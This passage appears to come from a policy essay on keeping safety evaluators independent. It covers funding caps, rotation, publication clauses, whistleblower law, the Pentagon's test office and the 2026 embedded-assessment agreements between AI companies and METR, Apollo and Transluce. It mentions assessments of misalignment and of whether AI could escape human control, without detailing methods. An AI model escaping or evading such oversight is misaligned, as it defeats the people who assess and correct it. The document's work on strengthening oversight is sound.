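A rule about owning shares in a company may not cover an evaluator's hope of being bought by that company. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A small company that tests drones could have the same problem if its founders hope a weapons maker will buy it.

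Neither recusal nor divestment reaches a bias that has nothing to do with money, like that of the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments.

### Several funders and a job elsewhere

A laboratory can limit how much of its budget comes from any one funder. The right limit depends on its savings and how long it would need to replace the money. The laboratory described earlier spends $2 million a year and has $400,000 in savings. If it would need a year to find a new funder, no funder should supply more than $400,000 a year, or 20 percent of its budget. If it would need two years, the limit falls to 10 percent. Two offices of the Department of Defense should count as one funder if the same secretary could cut funding from both.

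There is little evidence that limiting how much money comes from any one funder preserves independence. The nuclear analysts whom Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed disagreed about whether having several donors made them freer. A cap also does little if all the funders want the same thing.

METR is funded by donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But companies give it free access to their models, which it could not easily replace, so an evaluator may depend on a company that has never paid it.

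Anthropic would eventually like a pooled fund or government money to pay evaluators, and planned to propose by December 15 how governments could support them. Such funding might make evaluators less dependent on AI companies, but in military work the government is the customer, so money from a civilian science agency would be safer than money from the department whose weapons the evaluators test.

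A secure job elsewhere protects a researcher's income if she offends a sponsor, as it protected Garwin and the members of JASON. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or an eligible nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for two years, and then for up to two more, while she keeps her post. The evidence that this safeguard works comes mostly from a few well-known careers. A secure job offers less protection if her home institution also needs defense money, and it cannot restore a security clearance she has lost.

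### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is meant to make a future job less tempting, but American rules barely restrict the technical advice a researcher gives inside her new company.

A rule could bar safety researchers, for a year after clearing a system, from taking money from its maker or helping any company prepare for the test they ran. They could still work on other AI models, so their knowledge would stay current. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a ban like this, which applies only after a favorable report.

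But experts in their model can only hide faults, whereas a real researcher who wanted to work for the maker could exaggerate a fault to avoid the ban. A ban after every report would remove that incentive but would deter more people. Neither version would address the behavior of the patent examiners, who also favored nearby firms that never hired them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among the company's protocols for outside assessors, but the pilots are too new to show whether these work.

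### Rotation of nuclear plant inspectors

Rotating people between posts limits the friendship and familiarity that can weaken their independence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they see the same managers nearly every day. It has long limited them to seven years at one plant to keep them objective.

The commission's experience doesn't show how much rotation helps, because it has no comparison group of inspectors who stayed. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio illustrates one limit of rotation. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general later concluded that officials had let the plant run past the date they first wanted for an inspection, largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown. Managers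 at headquarters made that decision, so rotating resident inspectors could not have prevented it.

Better evidence comes from a bank in Argentina that regularly reassigned its loan officers. Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini found in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010) that officers who expected to hand over a borrower soon wrote more accurate reports and included more bad news. An officer's career suffered less if she reported a problem herself than if her successor discovered it. By analogy, a safety researcher might be more candid about a system if she knew that a colleague would repeat her tests next year.

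Rotation also loses the departing researcher's knowledge of the program. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that accounting fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client than later. A new researcher on a weapons program may be impartial and still miss problems her predecessor would have caught. Overlapping terms would reduce this problem, if the program can find two qualified people with clearances.

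### A contractual right to publish

In 1995 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, withdrew a paper showing that cheaper thyroid drugs worked as well as a leading brand. The brand's maker had paid for the study. Dong's job was reasonably secure, but her contract required the company's written consent to publish, and the university told her it would not defend her if the company sued. The paper came out in 1997, after the dispute had become public.

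Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined the plans for 44 drug trials that companies had started in Denmark in the mid-1990s and found limits on publication in 40 of them. None of the published papers mentioned these limits. A researcher should therefore ask for the right to describe her contract as well as the right to publish.

A good publication clause would let the sponsor remove only specified kinds of information, give it a fixed number of days to object, and treat silence as consent. University researchers already get much of this protection when a contracting officer agrees in writing that their work is fundamental research. The clause doesn't help once information is classified, because a contract can't authorize its release. It also doesn't help a researcher who is too worried about her next contract to invoke it.

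### Reforming prepublication review

Reformers such as the Knight Institute want agencies to review less writing. The simplest changes would be to require people to submit only writing likely to contain secrets, hold agencies to a deadline, and make reviewers explain each cut. An author could then appeal to someone outside the agency.

The government already has a suitable appeals body for other disputes. Under the executive order on classification, people who hold secret information may challenge its classification without punishment, and if the agency refuses or takes too long, they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. In appeals over old government records, the panel has released at least part of well over half the documents it has ruled on. This is evidence that outsiders to an agency often disagree with it, though it doesn't mean that agencies wrongly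 withhold most secrets, because people probably appeal when they have a good case.

However, the order does not allow these challenges for writing submitted for prepublication review. A cleared researcher who thinks her finding is harmless should therefore challenge the classification of the original test report before she writes a paper about it. Congress or the president could extend the panel's role to manuscripts. Even then, she might be as reluctant to appeal as Timothy Edgar was.

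### Reporting to inspectors general and Congress

A researcher who can't warn the public may still be able to warn someone with a clearance. A federal law forbids defense contractors from punishing employees who report violations of law, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The law protects reports to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, but not reports to the press. Intelligence agencies and their contractors have separate rules, and another law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected report.

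These rules suit misconduct better than scientific disagreement. If an officer hides a failed test, a researcher can report it with some confidence that the rules cover her. If he accepts an error rate that she considers too high, he may not have broken any law, and it isn't clear that a danger to foreign civilians counts as a danger to public safety.

Reporting to an inspector general has sometimes worked, but only with help. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found the complaint credible and urgent, and by law the acting director of national intelligence had seven days to send it to Congress. He withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received it weeks later, after the inspector general had told the intelligence committees about it. Trump removed the inspector general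 in April 2020.

In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors. A researcher should therefore know how to reach a congressional committee directly and which secure channel to use, because she could lose her clearance for using the wrong one.

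### Whistleblower bills for AI workers

Workers at AI companies have less protection when they see a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about security weaknesses in AI systems or a company's failure to respond to a serious danger. Workers who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and receive double back pay, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025.

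California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for safety at the developers it covers when they report a catastrophic risk, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The law would probably do little to protect a researcher who objected to a lawful military use of her company's model.

The federal bill would fill some of this gap because it covers national security dangers. But it would protect a researcher's current job better than her future career, because an AI company that declines to hire her isn't retaliating against an employee. Neither law would let her show classified evidence to someone without clearance.

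### An office whose independence is in law

Congress can also protect the office that receives bad news. In 1983 it created a director of operational test and evaluation at the Pentagon because it doubted that the armed services would test their own weapons honestly. The Senate confirms the director, who reports to the secretary of defense without anyone else's approval. The director also reports to Congress each year, and the secretary may comment on that report. A major weapon can't enter full production until the director has reported on whether its tests were adequate and whether it works in realistic conditions.

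The office has had some success. Tests that it monitored in 1985 helped persuade Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to cancel the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that had already cost about $1.8 billion. Its annual reports listed faults in the F-35 fighter for years, and the plane did not get approval for full production until March 2024, after the office had finished its evaluation. By then, however, Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 of the planes under "low-rate" production.

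In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to stop using support contractors. He said that a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. According to CNN, they came after the office decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. The timing suggests a link, but Hegseth was cutting staff across the department, and some duplication is plausible in an office that checks other testers' work.

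The law protected the office's existence and its right to report, but not its staffing. The director can still criticize a weapon but has fewer people to find out what is wrong with it. This matters for AI because the office had issued its first detailed rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous weapons only a few months before it lost staff. A stronger law would set a minimum budget or staff size and require the secretary to tell Congress before cutting either.

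### Pairing cleared researchers with outsiders

A defense institution could pair each cleared researcher with a reviewer who has no clearance and no defense money. The aim is to separate the parts of a test that have to be secret from those that don't. No AI safety program is known to have tried this pairing.

Before the cleared researcher sees any classified data, she and the reviewer would agree on a test plan that defines an error, sets the number of trials and specifies which result counts as failure. The reviewer would then run the same test on a public model with unclassified images. Afterwards, the cleared researcher would report whether she had followed the plan and, if officials allowed it, whether the system had passed.

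The researcher in the earlier example cut a system's reported error rate from 8 percent to 2.5 percent by leaving out the smoke trials and the mistakes that an operator would have caught. If the plan had counted those trials, she would have had to report 8 percent first and then explain each change. If the reviewer's public model had failed 12 percent of the time, he would also have had a reason to ask why hers did so much better.

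Plans agreed in advance seem to restrain wishful thinking. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with papers whose methods a journal had approved before anyone saw the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of those with preapproved methods. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses when a journal approves their methods in advance, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

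The arrangement could fail if the public model doesn't resemble the secret one. Only the reviewer can safely make suggestions about where to look, because even a hint from the cleared researcher might reveal what she has seen. A reviewer who is her friend or former colleague may not challenge her very hard. A second cleared person from another office would still have to check the secret half of the work.

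### The 2026 evaluator agreements

In the fall of 2026, outside evaluators began working inside AI companies on terms that resemble a defense contract, receiving secrets and accepting limits on what they may publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In November, OpenAI made agreements with the research groups METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce.

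The agreements now limit companies' vetoes more strictly. Anthropic could have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the three METR researchers say they changed none of their conclusions. Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings. At OpenAI, Transluce has editorial control of its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), so OpenAI in effect has a veto over those results.

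Anthropic can require METR to remove information that Anthropic judges to fall into categories set in advance. But METR can publish its opinion of the cuts and describe the access it actually had (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader right than the October terms describe. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the removals and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

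A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the cuts. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White acknowledged that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The right to announce a redaction therefore let readers know that evidence was missing but did not help them judge it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgment, since the science has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control. Without such methods, two honest experts could read the same secret evidence differently.

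OpenAI can also affect when and how evaluators publish. It receives Transluce's report before release, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix faults before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, as long as the delay is limited. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

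Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An employee with a complaint might still hesitate to come forward if OpenAI must be involved.

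The companies still control access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. Before Anthropic's October announcement, Gyges argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and Anthropic describes the arrangement as voluntary. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but the two hope to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some of the same reasons to be tactful as a contractor who wants their contract renewed.

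### Which terms could survive in classified work

A defense institution can agree not to alter a researcher's conclusions in the classified version of her work, even if it can't promise to let her publish classified findings. It can also accept Apollo's rule against cutting a finding merely because it is unfavorable. The executive order on classification already forbids officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, so a clause adopting Apollo's rule would mainly give her something specific to cite.

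Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This arrangement could work better in government than in a company, because congressional committees, the Pentagon's inspector general and its operational test office all have people with clearances, and none of them answers to the office buying the weapon. They might be able to read a secret test report in full, whereas the British committee could not read METR's.

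A researcher's right to say that redactions mattered is harder to preserve, because even that statement might reveal a weakness. Officials could approve two sentences before the tests begin, one stating that readers can still judge her conclusions despite the cuts and the other that they can't. She would then publish whichever was true. This would give officials less chance to suppress an awkward answer, although they would probably refuse the arrangement for a program whose existence is secret.

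She could also keep successive drafts. In May 2026, METR published both the original and updated versions of a review of Anthropic and explained the differences (METR 2026). Drafts of a classified report would stay classified, but an inspector general could compare them to see whether her criticism had softened after the program office replied.

Deadlines only partly protect a researcher's independence, because a program office that agrees to answer within 30 days can't bind an intelligence agency that also has to review the paper. Similarly, an office that guarantees her funding for a fixed term can't guarantee that she will keep her clearance.

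### What to ask for before accepting a defense role

A researcher has the most bargaining power before she signs a contract. In the list below, a term is "tested" if people have used it and there is some record of how it worked, though not necessarily in military AI. It is "plausible" if the support for it is indirect, and "untried" if there is no known example in comparable defense work.

1. A written test plan, agreed before she sees the results, that lists the evidence she needs. She records any request that the program refuses. (Tested in other sciences.)
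2. A guaranteed job to return to, at an employer that doesn't depend on the same program. (Tested.)
3. Written confirmation of which parts of her work are fundamental research that she may publish without approval. (Tested at universities.)
4. For everything else, an answer within 30 days and a written reason for each cut. (Plausible.)
5. Funding for a fixed term, which the program can't end because of what she finds. (Plausible.)
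6. The right to send her full, unaltered report to a named office outside the program. (Plausible.)
7. A year after a favorable report in which she takes no money from the system's maker. (Plausible.)
8. An approved public sentence on whether redactions affected her conclusions. (Tested at AI companies, untried in classified work.)
9. An outside reviewer without a clearance, who helps write the test plan and repeats what he can in public. (Untried.)

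A famous scientist might get most of these terms, and a laboratory with ten employees might get two. An employee of an AI company would first have to persuade her employer to negotiate for her. If a researcher can get only a few terms, the sixth is probably the most important, because secrecy makes it easy for people embarrassed by a bad result to keep it to themselves. Researchers who asked for the same terms together would be harder to replace with someone less demanding.

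| Safeguard | Pressure it acts on | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden financial and personal ties | Experiments, with mixed results | Advisers may exaggerate, and readers may not discount enough |
| Recusal and divestment | Shares and other direct interests | Long use, but little measurement | Misses loyalty and hopes of a sale |
| Several funders, each with a cap | Fear of losing a grant | Interviews that disagree | Funders may all want the same thing |
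| Secure job elsewhere | Fear of losing income | Individual careers | Does not protect a clearance or a right to publish |
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a future job | Mostly theory | May miss other possible employers |
| Rotation | Friendship and familiarity | Good evidence from one bank | Loses expertise and does not reach managers |
| Right to publish | A sponsor's control of results | Drug trials and the 2026 agreements | Classification overrides it |
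| Reformed prepublication review | Delay and excessive cuts | Appeals over old records | Authors may still avoid offending reviewers |
| Protected reporting | Retaliation for reporting misconduct | Individual cases | The president can remove inspectors general, and ordinary disagreement may not qualify |
| Office protected by law | Pressure from weapons programs | Four decades of operational testing | The secretary can cut its staff |
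| Uncleared reviewer | Shared assumptions and shifting standards | Indirect, from psychology papers | The public test may not resemble the secret one |
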